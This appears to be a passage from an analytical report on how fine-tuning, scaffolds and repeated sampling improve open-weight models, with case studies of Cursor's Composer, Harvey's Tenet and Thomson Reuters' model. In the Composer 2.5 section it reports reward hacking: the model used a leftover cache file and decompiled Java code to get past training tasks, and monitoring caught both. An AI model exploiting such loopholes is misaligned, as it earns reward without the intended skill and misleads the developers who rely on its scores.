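Harmon and colleagues found that mixing in even a small share of the original weights made Qwen2.5-Coder-7B worse and OpenThinker3-7B much worse. OpenThinker-7B improved slightly overall but also lost some correct answers. The researchers suspect that long training had moved the weights too far apart to average well. They also merged only two models at a time, whereas earlier work often combined eight or more.

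### Can fine-tuning add facts?

Facts are harder to teach a model than habits such as checking a result. Each fact needs its own examples, often in several wordings, before the model can recall it when asked in a new way. Reinforcement learning is even less suited to teaching facts, because a model will rarely guess a fact it doesn't know correctly and earn a reward.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that, during fine-tuning, a model learned answers that were new to it much more slowly than answers that fitted what it already knew. As it learned the new answers, it became more likely to give false answers to other questions. Continued pretraining on an expanded corpus, as Yang proposes, avoids some of this difficulty but needs far more text than ordinary fine-tuning.

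An apparent counterexample comes from a project by the start-up Engram and Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers. The project used synthetic files that Harvey created for a fictional law firm. According to gmagazine, an online outlet that summarised Harvey's account, Qwen3.8-27B processed about 100 million tokens of these files. The system condensed them into a million tokens of structured notes and stored some knowledge in the model's weights. The share of grading criteria it met rose by more than 15%, and it used 58% fewer tokens on completed tasks. But the notes and the weights changed together, so the result doesn't show how much the change in weights contributed.

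Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) separates the two effects. Claude models wrote notes about a synthetic firm, and the notes stayed fixed while Qwen3.8-27B was trained with GRPO on tasks about that firm. The training changed a small add-on to the weights and rewarded both correct answers and low cost. Engram repeated the experiment on its own internal documents and on a retailer's synthetic database, using GLM-5.3-Flash for the database. The trained models were 7 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the same models with the same notes but no training. According to Engram, they also beat frontier models that had the notes.

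Engram then changed the notes without retraining the models. After 23 million tokens of edits, a trained model still did better than an untrained one. Engram concludes that its models had learned which notes to read and when to check the original files, rather than simply memorising the contents. The test questions were new but concerned the same organisations as the training tasks, so the models may also have learned some facts during training. Still, most of the evidence suggests that they got better at finding information.

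Training cost 5–30% as much as building the notes, so a developer can add this skill fairly cheaply once the notes exist. Engram also draws on Cartridges, an academic method. AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure* explains that Cartridges uses synthetic conversations about a document collection to train a compact memory, which the model can load when needed. Like written notes, this memory gives the model access to facts without putting them all in its weights.

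## How much do tools, scaffolds and repeated attempts add?

Developers can raise a model's scores in many ways without changing its weights. They can give it notes to look up, a calculator or a web browser. They can also let it think for longer, run several copies of it at once, or have it try a problem many times and keep one attempt. These methods need little or no training, but most of them make every task more expensive to run.

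### The 2023 survey

Davidson and colleagues sorted the methods known in 2023 into five types:

- tools, such as a web browser;
- prompting, which changes the text given to the model, for example by adding solved examples;
- scaffolding, meaning programs that structure the model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it;
- solution choice, which generates several answers and picks one;
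- data, meaning better examples for fine-tuning.

They then estimated each method's compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more pretraining compute would produce the same improvement. Most methods had a gain of more than 5x, and some more than 20x. When a method needed fine-tuning, it typically cost less than 1% as much as pretraining. The table lists some methods that don't change the main model's weights.

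| Method | Tested on | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | many benchmarks | over 9 | 10 times |
| LATS, an agent that searches a tree of possible actions | short programming problems | over 10 | about 80 times |
| A second model rates 100 solutions and picks one | mathematics | over 26 | 200 times |
| Drawing a million candidate programs instead of a thousand | contest programming | over 100 | 1,000 times |

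These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They took their data from the papers that introduced each method, whose authors may have picked benchmarks that suited it. Some estimates also rest on very few data points. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 15 points with roughly ten times the training compute. LATS beat an older agent by 39 points, so its estimated gain was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(39/15), or about 400. If GPT-4's lead had been 20 points, the same calculation would have given about 90.

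A high figure can also mean that extra pretraining hardly helps on that benchmark. If a bare model can't do a task at all, such as running a chemistry experiment, the measure is meaningless, so the survey gives no figure for many scaffolds.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which draws on the survey, notes that nearly all of the survey's methods date from 2022 and 2023, so they are weak evidence about the long-run trend. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applies the same measure to newer models and estimates that learning to reason at length improved them about as much as 10 times the pretraining compute would have, with a range from 1 to 100 times. That is similar to many of the older estimates, but it includes the effect of training as well as of longer thinking. Step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique, but developers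 now train models to do it, so anyone who downloads a recent reasoning model already has most of that gain and can't add it again.

### Tools, sub-agents and longer thinking

Tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter help most when the model would otherwise have to guess, as with a long multiplication or yesterday's news. Sometimes a scaffold helps mainly by removing an obstacle. In tests by Oh and colleagues, for example, a simple harness more than tripled base models' coverage on one benchmark.

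In a simple scaffold, much of the cost comes from processing the whole record again at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a 50-step job ends with 100,000 tokens in the context, but the model has processed about 2.5 million in total. Some providers charge less for repeated text. Splitting the job among five sub-agents, each with ten steps and its own context, cuts the total to 550,000 tokens, plus whatever the coordinating model processes.

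Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* reports a test of sub-agents on LAB Diligence, a task in which a model must search up to 80 million tokens of documents about a company for legal risks, then write a memo for a possible buyer. Frontier models and off-the-shelf coding agents met at most 43.8% of the grading criteria. Harvey and Baseten then built a recursive scaffold that keeps the documents in a programming environment. A root model searches and slices them with code and delegates parts of the analysis to sub-agents. With the open-weight model GLM-5.2 as the root, the system met 46.1% of the criteria. Fine-tuning GLM-5.2 on records of its own more thorough runs raised this to 60.1%, largely because the model had delegated too little of the reading before fine-tuning.

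The 2.3-point gap between 43.8% and 46.1% doesn't measure what the scaffold adds to GLM-5.2, because 43.8% is the best score among several models and agents. The 14-point gain from training comes from a direct comparison. GLM-5.2 needed training before it could use the scaffold well.

Longer thinking can also help, as budget forcing did for s1, but separate attempts often help more for the same budget. In *Scaling over Scaling* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 53.3% on AIME 2024 with 32 parallel attempts and 30.0% when it used the same budget for sequential reasoning. In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025), separate attempts raised coverage much more than repeated self-revision with the same number of tokens in both models tested. They also needed less computation because the contexts were shorter.

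### Repeated attempts need a way to choose

*A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the value of repeated attempts by two factors: coverage, and how well the system picks out a correct answer. The chance of submitting a right answer is

P(at least one attempt is right) × P(the system picks a right one, if there is one).

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question on 30% of attempts, the same wrong answer on 40%, and scattered other answers on the rest. With a perfect checker, ten attempts would succeed 97% of the time. Without a checker, the usual method is to take the most common answer, and with more attempts this is more likely to select the answer the model gives most often. Here that answer is wrong, so a vote over 100 attempts is right only about 11% of the time, compared with 30% for a single attempt, and a vote over 1,000 is almost never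 right. If the right answer came up on 40% of attempts and the common mistake on 30%, the vote over 100 would be right about 89% of the time.

An imperfect checker also limits the gain. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and its checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. Only about 9% of the accepted answers will be right, however many attempts the model makes.

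Programming problems often come with sample tests, which are a good way to check attempts. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 100 contest problems to each of five low-cost models, including GLM-5 and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With one attempt per problem, the models solved 419 of the 500 pairs of model and problem. With three attempts, at least one program was correct in 457 pairs, and picking the program that passed the most sample tests gave a correct one in 453 of them.

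When each model instead read its own three programs and chose one, the total fell to 376, lower than with a single attempt. Most of that loss came from the software, because the choosing step often returned no usable answer. Submitting the first available program whenever that happened raised the total to 437.

Mathematics problems have no sample tests to check answers against. On 292 sets of three answers, letting the model choose one gave 186 correct results and voting gave 182, a difference that could easily be chance. One of the models, Qwen3-Next-80B, produced at least one right answer on 38 of 60 problems but submitted a right one on only 30.

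Open-ended work is harder still to check. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters trained an open Qwen model for professional work and then tried many ways of combining attempts. The best answer in the pool kept improving with more attempts, but reward models, which predict an answer's quality, were poor at finding it. Choosing with a reward model recovered about 15% of the gap between an average answer and the best one. Fusion, in which the model reads all the candidates and writes a new answer from them, recovered about 40%. Going from four model calls to eight brought no further gain on four of the five benchmark groups.

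Repeated attempts help least on questions that depend on factual knowledge. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that neither longer thinking nor repeated sampling reliably raised accuracy on such questions. Repeated sampling did reduce false answers, but largely because the models declined to answer more often.

Even with a perfect checker, progress slows once the easier problems are solved. To have a 90% chance of at least one success, a model needs about 22 attempts at a problem it solves 10% of the time, 230 at one it solves 1% of the time, and 2,300 at one it solves 0.1% of the time. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) attributes the plateau in repeated sampling under practical budgets to this growth in the number of attempts needed.

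Agents also can't always undo their actions. For tasks in phone-style apps, Yang and colleagues had models draft several plans, choose one and carry it out, which lowered the average success rate by more than 4 points. With two of the models, many plans or choices were missing or malformed and the agent never started work, so the test doesn't show whether comparing plans would help if the software worked properly. Having DeepSeek V4.1 Flash review its own progress every two steps cut its successes from 78 to 55 out of 160.

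### Searching for one good solution

Some problems, such as making a program run faster, have a score to improve instead of a right answer. Google's AlphaEvolve searches for better programs by having Gemini models modify earlier ones. It runs and scores each new program, then uses the results to write the next prompts, without changing the models' weights.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) adds training to this kind of search. Its method, TTT-Discover, trains gpt-oss-120b on a single problem. In each of 50 steps, the model writes 512 programs, building on earlier solutions that look promising. Reinforcement learning on the results then updates a small add-on to the weights. A run costs about $500. At the end, the team keeps the best solution and has no further use for the trained model. TTT-Discover therefore falls between scaffolding and training.

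Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but here only the best attempt matters. Leaving out a drift penalty, TTT-Discover gives attempt i the weight

wᵢ = e^(βRᵢ) / M − 1,

where Rᵢ is the attempt's score, M is the average of e^(βR) over its group, and β sets how strongly the best attempts dominate. Suppose four attempts score 0, 0, 1.0 and 1.1. GRPO would give the two good ones similar weights, +0.90 and +1.09. With β at 20, TTT-Discover gives the best one +2.52 and the other −0.52, so it makes even a good attempt less likely if a better one exists.

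The next table compares the results with earlier records and with 25,600 independent attempts by the same model without training. The goal in the first three problems is to find tighter mathematical bounds. TriMul is a contest to write fast code for a matrix operation on graphics processors, timed here in microseconds on an Nvidia H100.

| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | Untrained model | TTT-Discover |
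|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul (lower is better) | 1,371 | none | 5,390 | 1,161 |

TTT-Discover set records on three of these four problems, though repeated attempts alone beat AlphaEvolve on the Erdős problem. The gain was largest on TriMul, where the untrained model's best program was slower than the fifth-best human entry. In another contest for processor code, TTT-Discover did not significantly beat the best human.

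The untrained model started from scratch each time, while TTT-Discover could build on earlier solutions, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of training. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same search with reuse of earlier solutions but without training. That search reached 0.9537 on the second inequality, so reuse explains most of the rise from 0.9344 to 0.9591.

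Liu and colleagues then replaced the training with a written memory. Every few steps, the model records practical lessons from failed programs and ideas from successful ones, and later prompts include the relevant entries. With its weights fixed, the model beat the published scores for test-time training on all five mathematics problems they tried. With gpt-oss-120b, it reached 1.502745 on the first inequality. On the smaller Qwen3-8B, the memory method used 83–85% less computation than training. Combining memory with training gave worse results than memory alone on both problems where they tried it. However, many of the margins are very small, and they didn't test TriMul, where TTT-Discover had gained the most.

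### Does training absorb the gains?

Davidson and colleagues suspected that combining several methods would yield much less than the product of their separate gains, but had too little data to check. Chen and colleagues have since tested one combination. They applied Fusion, with three attempts and one call to combine them, to both the original Qwen3.5-397B and their trained version. The scores are averages over four groups of benchmarks.

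| Model | One attempt | With Fusion | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3.5-397B | 65.1% | 71.2% | 6.1 points |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | 71.9% | 73.9% | 2.0 points |

The trained model with Fusion scored 73.9%, below the 78.0% it would have scored if the gains from training and Fusion simply added up. Training had therefore already provided about two-thirds of Fusion's gain. With one attempt and without Fusion, the trained model slightly beat the original with Fusion, at about a quarter of the running cost.

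This fits the finding by Oh and colleagues that retries usually help less after post-training. In a mathematics example from *Beyond Compression* (2026), the base model Qwen3-4B solved 10.5% of problems on a single attempt and 68% within 224 attempts, or 6.5 times as many. Distillation raised both rates, to 68.4% and 94%, but reduced the gain from retries to a factor of 1.4.

Training replaces less of a scaffold's benefit when the scaffold supplies something the model's weights can't hold. No amount of training would let GLM-5.2 recall 80 million tokens of a client's documents it had never seen. On Harvey's task, training made the scaffold more useful, because the model learned when to delegate.

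### Do scaffolds favour open developers?

Most scaffolds need only a model's text output, so they work with closed models too. Harvey tested several models on the corporate law part of APEX Agents, a benchmark of professional tasks, and replaced the usual scaffold with its own. The open-weight model Kimi K3's score rose from 58.8% to 67.5%. Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5 improved by 7.7%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 4.2% worse. A better scaffold can therefore help an open model without bringing it closer to the frontier.

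A cheaper model can make more attempts for the same money, but it isn't always good value. The next table shows what some of the options cost in tests by Yang and colleagues, who compared the low-cost models with one attempt by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

| Task | Model and method | Solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one attempt | 46 of 60 | $0.051 |
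| Mathematics | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, three attempts, model chooses | 52 of 60 | $0.176 |
| Mathematics | Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 57 of 60 | $0.103 |
| Programming | GLM-5, one attempt | 66 of 100 | $0.103 |
| Programming | GLM-5, two attempts, sample tests choose | 81 of 100 | $0.212 |
| Programming | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one attempt | 99 of 100 | $0.013 |
| Programming | Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 93 of 100 | $0.028 |

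In mathematics, the extra attempts made DeepSeek's model more expensive than Opus while still leaving it behind. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, which are about half as high, it would cost less than Opus. In programming, GLM-5 gained 15 points from a second attempt, but choosing a better model would have gained more and cost far less. (Opus also solved 99 once the team installed a missing software library.)

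With open weights, developers can train a model to use a scaffold, as Harvey did with GLM-5.2, or run TTT-Discover, which has to update the model's weights as it works. Someone who can only send prompts to a closed model can't do either. The memory method that beat TTT-Discover on mathematics problems doesn't require access to the weights, so users of closed models can adopt it too.

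## How far have companies taken open models in their own fields?

Open weights let a company train a model inside the software where the model will be used. Three companies described such projects in detail in 2026: the code-editor company Cursor, the legal AI company Harvey, and Thomson Reuters, which sells news and legal and tax information.

| Model | Company | Starting checkpoint | Training |
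|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 and 2.5 | Cursor | Kimi K2.5 | continued pretraining on code, then reinforcement learning |
| Tenet | Harvey | Kimi K3 | reinforcement learning on legal work |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | Thomson Reuters | Qwen3.5-397B | value changes, continued pretraining, preference tuning, reinforcement learning |

The companies compared their results with the starting models that Moonshot and Alibaba had released. Those models could already reason and use tools, so the gains come on top of the original developers' post-training.

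### Practising the job itself

Cursor tested candidate models on how well they predicted its own code, what they knew about programming and how well they tracked a program's state. It chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. After outsiders reported the choice, Moonshot confirmed it and said that Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership (quoted in Willison, 2026).

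According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor spent most of the continued pretraining on sequences of 32,000 tokens, followed by a shorter stage at 256,000 tokens and some fine-tuning on coding tasks. For reinforcement learning, Cursor ran a copy of its production software, so the model trained with the tools it would have in the product, including tools to edit files, run commands and search the code and the web.

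When a long job overflows its context, Composer 2 summarises its work and continues from the summary. The final reward applies to every token in the chain, including the summaries, so training makes a summary that drops something important less likely. Cursor found that this method led to fewer errors and used far fewer tokens than a separate summarising prompt.

Cursor also removed GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts all produce working code and score 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99, with the last one losing a hundredth for poor style. GRPO would give that attempt a weight of −1.73, the same weight as if it had scored 0. Without the division, its weight is −0.0075.

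A further term in the reward discourages wasted effort:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q)),

where x is a weighted count of tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k at 1 and q at 0.5, for example, the first three units of effort cost 2.0, but three more after the 99th cost only 0.3. The model therefore learns to answer easy requests quickly without giving up on hard ones.

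Harvey made about 1,750 training tasks that imitate assignments from a law firm partner. In each task, the model gets a request of about 50 words and a folder in which the relevant facts are scattered among less important documents. It then has to write the finished work, which can take more than 1,000 turns.

Because a program can't check a legal memo the way it checks a sum, each task has a rubric of, on average, 50 pass-or-fail criteria, such as a fact the memo must state or a source it must cite. Another language model, Kimi 2.6, grades each attempt against the rubric. The reward combines the share of criteria met with the number of underlying legal issues solved, and adds a bonus for a perfect score.

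Harvey left Kimi K3's own weights alone and trained an add-on called a LoRA. Where the original model uses a weight matrix W, the adapted model uses

W + BA,

where B and A are two thin matrices that share an inner dimension of 64. For a matrix of 8,000 by 8,000, this means training about 1 million numbers instead of 64 million.

Thomson Reuters changed all of its model's weights and used the longest training recipe. Chen and colleagues first shifted the model's values toward a publicly drafted constitution, a document that sets out how an AI should behave. They then continued pretraining on professional text, which is unusual for a model that has already learned to follow instructions. After two rounds of preference tuning, they finished with reinforcement learning, partly in a research scaffold where a planner divides a question among separate workers and a reporter writes up their findings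 with citations.

To limit forgetting, the team mixed in material that exercised the model's older skills and kept testing it on a shortened set of general benchmarks. They did no large-scale distillation, so copying a stronger model doesn't explain the gains.

### Why Composer 2 gained 25 points on one test and 1 on another

Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, uses tasks from its engineers' working sessions. In one task, an engineer reports in a couple of lines that a scoring job fails even though its second and third attempts succeeded. The model has to compare the code with the server logs, ignore unrelated warnings and trace the fault to a bug in a build tool. Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% on CursorBench and Composer 2 scored 61.3%.

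On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software bugs in several programming languages, Composer 2 scored 73.7%. Moonshot reports 73.0% for Kimi K2.5, so by that comparison all of Cursor's training added 0.7 points.

The scaffold explains much of the difference. In Cursor's scaffold, Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which makes the gain 8.6 points. This comparison is fairer in that both models used the same software, but only Composer 2 had been trained in it. When Cursor ran Anthropic's Opus 4.6, it scored only 2 points below its self-reported result, while K2.5 scored almost 8 points below its own. Some of the 8.6 points probably come from Composer 2's familiarity with Cursor's tools. Cursor's customers benefit from the whole gain, but it overstates how much better the model became at fixing bugs.

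The tasks differ too. The median CursorBench solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Verified. The median CursorBench request has 390 characters, while those on public benchmarks have 1,185 to 3,055. Cursor trained its model on this kind of large, vaguely described job, so one would expect the model to improve most on CursorBench.

SWE-bench Multilingual also leaves less room for improvement. In Cursor's scaffold, models from other companies scored between 65.1% and 76.8%, whereas on CursorBench they ranged from 36.0% to 63.9%. We can adjust for this difference in range by measuring the fraction of the gap to the best rival that Composer 2 closed.

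| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Best rival | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 91% |
| Terminal-Bench, all in Cursor's scaffold | 47.3% | 61.7% | 66.5% | 75% |
| Terminal-Bench, rivals' self-reported scores | 50.8% | 61.7% | 77.3% | 41% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, all in Cursor's scaffold | 65.1% | 73.7% | 76.8% | 74% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, rivals' self-reported scores | 73.0% | 73.7% | 77.8% | 15% |

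Terminal-Bench measures how well models complete tasks in a computer's command line. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was always the highest-scoring rival in Cursor's scaffold. Its Terminal-Bench score there counts five tasks as failures because OpenAI's safety filters blocked them.

In Cursor's scaffold, Composer 2 closed about three-quarters or more of the gap on every test. When each model used its developer's preferred scaffold, Composer 2 closed less than half. Both results are valid, but only the second compares each model at its best. In that comparison, Composer 2 was clearly ahead of its starting checkpoint in command-line work, about level with it in fixing well-described bugs, and behind the March 2026 frontier in both.

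CursorBench deserves less weight than a public test because Cursor writes the tasks, runs the models and grades the results. The CursorBench scores that Epoch AI publishes come from Cursor's leaderboard, so they aren't an independent measurement. Contamination is also possible even with private tasks, which Cursor argues rule it out. Cursor later disclosed that an old copy of its code had accidentally ended up in the training data of Grok 4.5, a model it helped make, giving Grok an advantage of unknown size.

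### Tenet's gains in legal work

Harvey's main test is its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), an open-source collection of more than 1,200 tasks. Tenet fully passed almost twice as many held-out LAB tasks as Kimi K3, an increase of 9 percentage points.

A piece of work passes in full only if it meets every criterion in the rubric, so the full-pass rate is very sensitive to small improvements. If a model improved 9% of its answers from 49 of 50 criteria to all 50, its full-pass rate would rise by 9 points, but the average share of criteria met would rise by less than 0.2 points. Harvey attributes the improvement to more detailed answers and better citations, which is consistent with a model that was often close to a full pass already. A lawyer who has to check everything by hand may still value a memo with nothing missing far more than one with a single gap.

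The scores are not strictly comparable. Harvey ran its own test of Tenet, using the public scaffold plus a tool for declaring a task finished. For base models, it used scores from Vals, an independent testing company that runs LAB on its own software with slightly different instructions for the grader. Harvey says Vals's scores closely track those from its own methods, but it doesn't quantify the difference.

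Tenet's full-pass rate rose by 2 points on a newer set of contract tasks. Harvey calls this state of the art, but the held-out set has only 50 tasks, so the gain is one task. At a score of around 12%, the standard error is 4.6 points.

Harvey also tested Tenet on two agent benchmarks that it had kept out of training, and reports that Tenet did substantially better than Kimi K3 on both. One was the corporate law part of APEX Agents, from the company Mercor. Harvey ran Tenet in Harvey's own scaffold but compared the result with scores Mercor had published for other models. The scaffold alone raises Kimi K3's score, so it accounts for part of Tenet's lead. Mercor had also helped Harvey collect expert data for training, which may have made the training data more similar in style to the benchmark.

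The other, Redline Bench, is better evidence that the skill carries over. It tests several rounds of contract negotiation, in which the model edits a document, receives the other side's changes and edits it again. Another company, Crosby, designed it, and Harvey used Crosby's standard scaffold and grading.

Training barely changed scores on tests of legal knowledge. On the hard questions in PRBench, a set of professional problems in law and finance, the share of criteria met rose from 36.0% to 36.8%, a difference within the range of chance. Harvey presents this as good news because training the model to work as an agent did not damage its knowledge. The result is also consistent with the community fine-tunes, where reinforcement learning improved knowledge only slightly. Apart from the finance questions, every benchmark Harvey describes is legal, so these results don't show whether Tenet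 lost ability in other fields.

Harvey trained other open models for narrower jobs. It had GLM-5.2 practise in the software its customers use, filling in review tables that extract the same facts from up to 10,000 documents at once. The trained version scored 3.6 points higher on answers and 12.1 points higher on citations than the strongest other models, and cost about a tenth as much to run. It learned to leave a cell blank when a question didn't apply and to cite the exact passage instead of padding its answer with references. Both habits are useful in review tables, but training for general chat does little to teach them.

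### Did Thomson gain seven months?

Thomson Reuters makes the most ambitious claim of the three. Chen and colleagues describe Qwen3.5-397B as roughly comparable to the best models of November 2025. They report that Thomson-1.0-Large beats Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and the open-weight GLM-5.2, both from June 2026, on a wide range of tasks. They conclude that their training matched up to seven months of progress by the best-funded AI companies.

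The main evidence for the claim is that the average score across 24 benchmarks rose from 73.0% to 78.5%. The table shows the four largest gains and all four losses.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson-1.0-Large | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 51.5% | 97.3% | +45.8 |
| Long context | 53.0% | 75.3% | +22.3 |
| Harvey's LAB | 70.6% | 85.7% | +15.1 |
| Legal summarisation | 82.5% | 90.0% | +7.5 |
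| Mathematics | 94.9% | 94.0% | −0.9 |
| Factuality | 76.2% | 73.7% | −2.5 |
| Programming | 43.9% | 39.9% | −4.0 |
| Robustness | 66.7% | 60.3% | −6.4 |

The political neutrality benchmark alone accounts for 35% of the total gain. A news company has good reason to want a neutral model, but neutrality changes what the model is willing to say more than what it can do. Without that benchmark, the average rises from 74.0% to 77.7%, so the gain is 3.7 points instead of 5.5. Thomson's lead over Kimi K3, which scored 33.5% on neutrality, falls from 2.8 points to 0.1.

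The rise in the long-context score is also odd. Snowdon, an intermediate version that had only had its values adjusted, already scored 74.6%. That adjustment is very unlikely to have taught the model to read long documents, and Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3.6-35B scored 73.8% on the same test. Something probably kept the original Qwen3.5-397B from using an ability it already had. With this test also excluded, Thomson's average on the other eight general benchmarks is only 0.9 points higher than its starting checkpoint's.

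The gain on LAB is more convincing because another company wrote that benchmark. Snowdon scored 56.3% on it, lower than the original model, so the improvement came from the later stages of training. Thomson scored 85.7%, close to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 (86.9%) and above Kimi K3 (83.7%).

More than half of the 24 benchmarks cover law, tax or journalism, the fields Thomson Reuters was training for. But in programming, Thomson is 17 points behind both Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and nearly 27 behind Kimi K3. Chen and colleagues describe programming as the only area with mild forgetting, though factuality and robustness also fell.

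The comparison with release dates has a more basic flaw. Qwen3.5-397B was at the level of November 2025 before Thomson Reuters trained it, yet it already outscored models released five to seven months later. It averaged 73.5% on the nine general benchmarks, against 73.3% for Sonnet 5, and 73.0% on the full set, against 71.9% for DeepSeek-V4 Pro, an April 2026 model. Passing a later model on these tests therefore doesn't amount to months of progress.

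The strongest model in the comparison, Opus 4.8, was no longer Anthropic's best by the summer of 2026. On CursorBench that July, it scored 62.3% and Fable 5 scored 70.5%. Thomson therefore came close to the best models of a few months earlier in legal and research work, but remained well behind in programming.

The recipe also raised the overall average of a second checkpoint, Qwen3.6-35B, from 71.7% to 74.6%. The pattern was similar, with better legal research and neutrality and slightly worse programming.

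Thomson Reuters also had experts judge over 3,000 conversations without knowing which system had written the answers. Overall, they preferred Thomson's answers to those of five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. The preference was clear on legal questions but less consistent on general ones. However, Thomson could search Reuters news and licensed legal databases, while the other systems could search only the web. The study shows what a company with valuable data can build from an open model, but it remains unclear how much of the advantage came from training.

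### Composer 2.5 in independent tests

Two months after Composer 2, Cursor released Composer 2.5, made from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes two main changes.

The first was to give the model 25 times as many synthetic tasks. Composer learns to solve most of its problems during training, so Cursor selects and creates harder ones as the run proceeds. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and Composer has to reimplement it so that the tests pass.

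Some of these tasks had loopholes. In one, Composer used a leftover cache file to work out what the deleted function had looked like. In another, it decompiled Java code to recover the missing part. Cursor caught both with monitoring software, but such tricks can earn a reward without improving the skill the task was meant to train.

The second change addressed a weakness of giving a single reward at the end of a long job. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist and then makes hundreds of good calls, the mistake hardly affects the reward. Cursor's method goes back to the step where the mistake occurred and inserts a hint, such as a list of the available tools. With the hint in its context, the model gives the bad call a lower probability. For that step only, training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint toward its probabilities with the hint. Because these targets come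 from the model itself, the method doesn't need a stronger model.

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ran both versions. The next table sets its results beside Cursor's own.

| Test | Tester | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.1 | Cursor | 52.2% | 63.2% | 11.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Cursor | 73.7% | 79.8% | 6.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Cursor | 61.7% | 69.3% | 7.6 |
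| Terminal-Bench 2 | Artificial Analysis | 64% | 66% | 2 |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA, questions about code | Artificial Analysis | 69% | 72% | 3 |
| SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA, hard software tasks | Artificial Analysis | 12% | 47% | 35 |

Artificial Analysis' *Cursor's Composer 2.5* (2026) reports that the model's overall score rose from 48 to 62. That put it third, behind Anthropic's Opus 4.7 at 66 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 65, each running in its own company's scaffold. The two leaders cost roughly 10 times as much per task as Composer 2.5's fast version and 60 times as much as its standard one.

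This is the best independent evidence that a company can take an open model close to the frontier in its own field. Cursor had called Composer 2 a frontier-level coding model, but Artificial Analysis writes that before 2.5 it wasn't clear that Composer belonged among the leading coding agents. Nearly all of the 14-point rise in the overall score comes from the hard software tasks. On Terminal-Bench, the one test both companies ran, Artificial Analysis measured a gain about a quarter the size of Cursor's.

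The gap to the frontier also varied by skill. Composer 2.5 roughly matched Opus 4.7 on the hard software tasks, but its best result on Terminal-Bench was 13 points below the 82.7% that Cursor cites as GPT-5.5's self-reported score.

### How long the lead lasted

Cursor's leaderboard shows how quickly a specialised model can fall behind once its developer stops updating it. In May 2026, Composer 2.5 was within 2 points of the best model on CursorBench 3.1. By July, on version 3.2, it scored 56.1% against 70.5% for Fable 5. By November, on version 4.0, which had longer tasks, it scored 27.7% against 57.8% for Opus 5.5. The tasks became harder between versions, so the drop in Composer's raw score means little, but as a share of the top score it fell from 98% to 80% and then 48%.

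Newer open models also overtook Composer 2.5. On version 3.2, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 60.8% without any of Cursor's training, nearly 5 points higher. Cursor's work on the older checkpoint still had some value, because Kimi K3 beat Composer 2.5 only at its highest settings, and the top one cost $2.70 per task, compared with $0.44 for Composer 2.5. At its lowest setting, Kimi K3 scored only 50.5% and still cost $0.99. By November, Composer 2.5 had lost its price advantage too. GLM 5.3 Flash, an open-weight model, scored 36.8% at $0.39 per task, while Composer 2.5 cost $0.68.

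Composer 2.5's gains over Composer 2 suggest that Kimi K2.5 could still learn more. But when Cursor released Composer 2.5, it announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times as much total compute. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* pointed out that Cursor might therefore soon stop relying on Moonshot's models.

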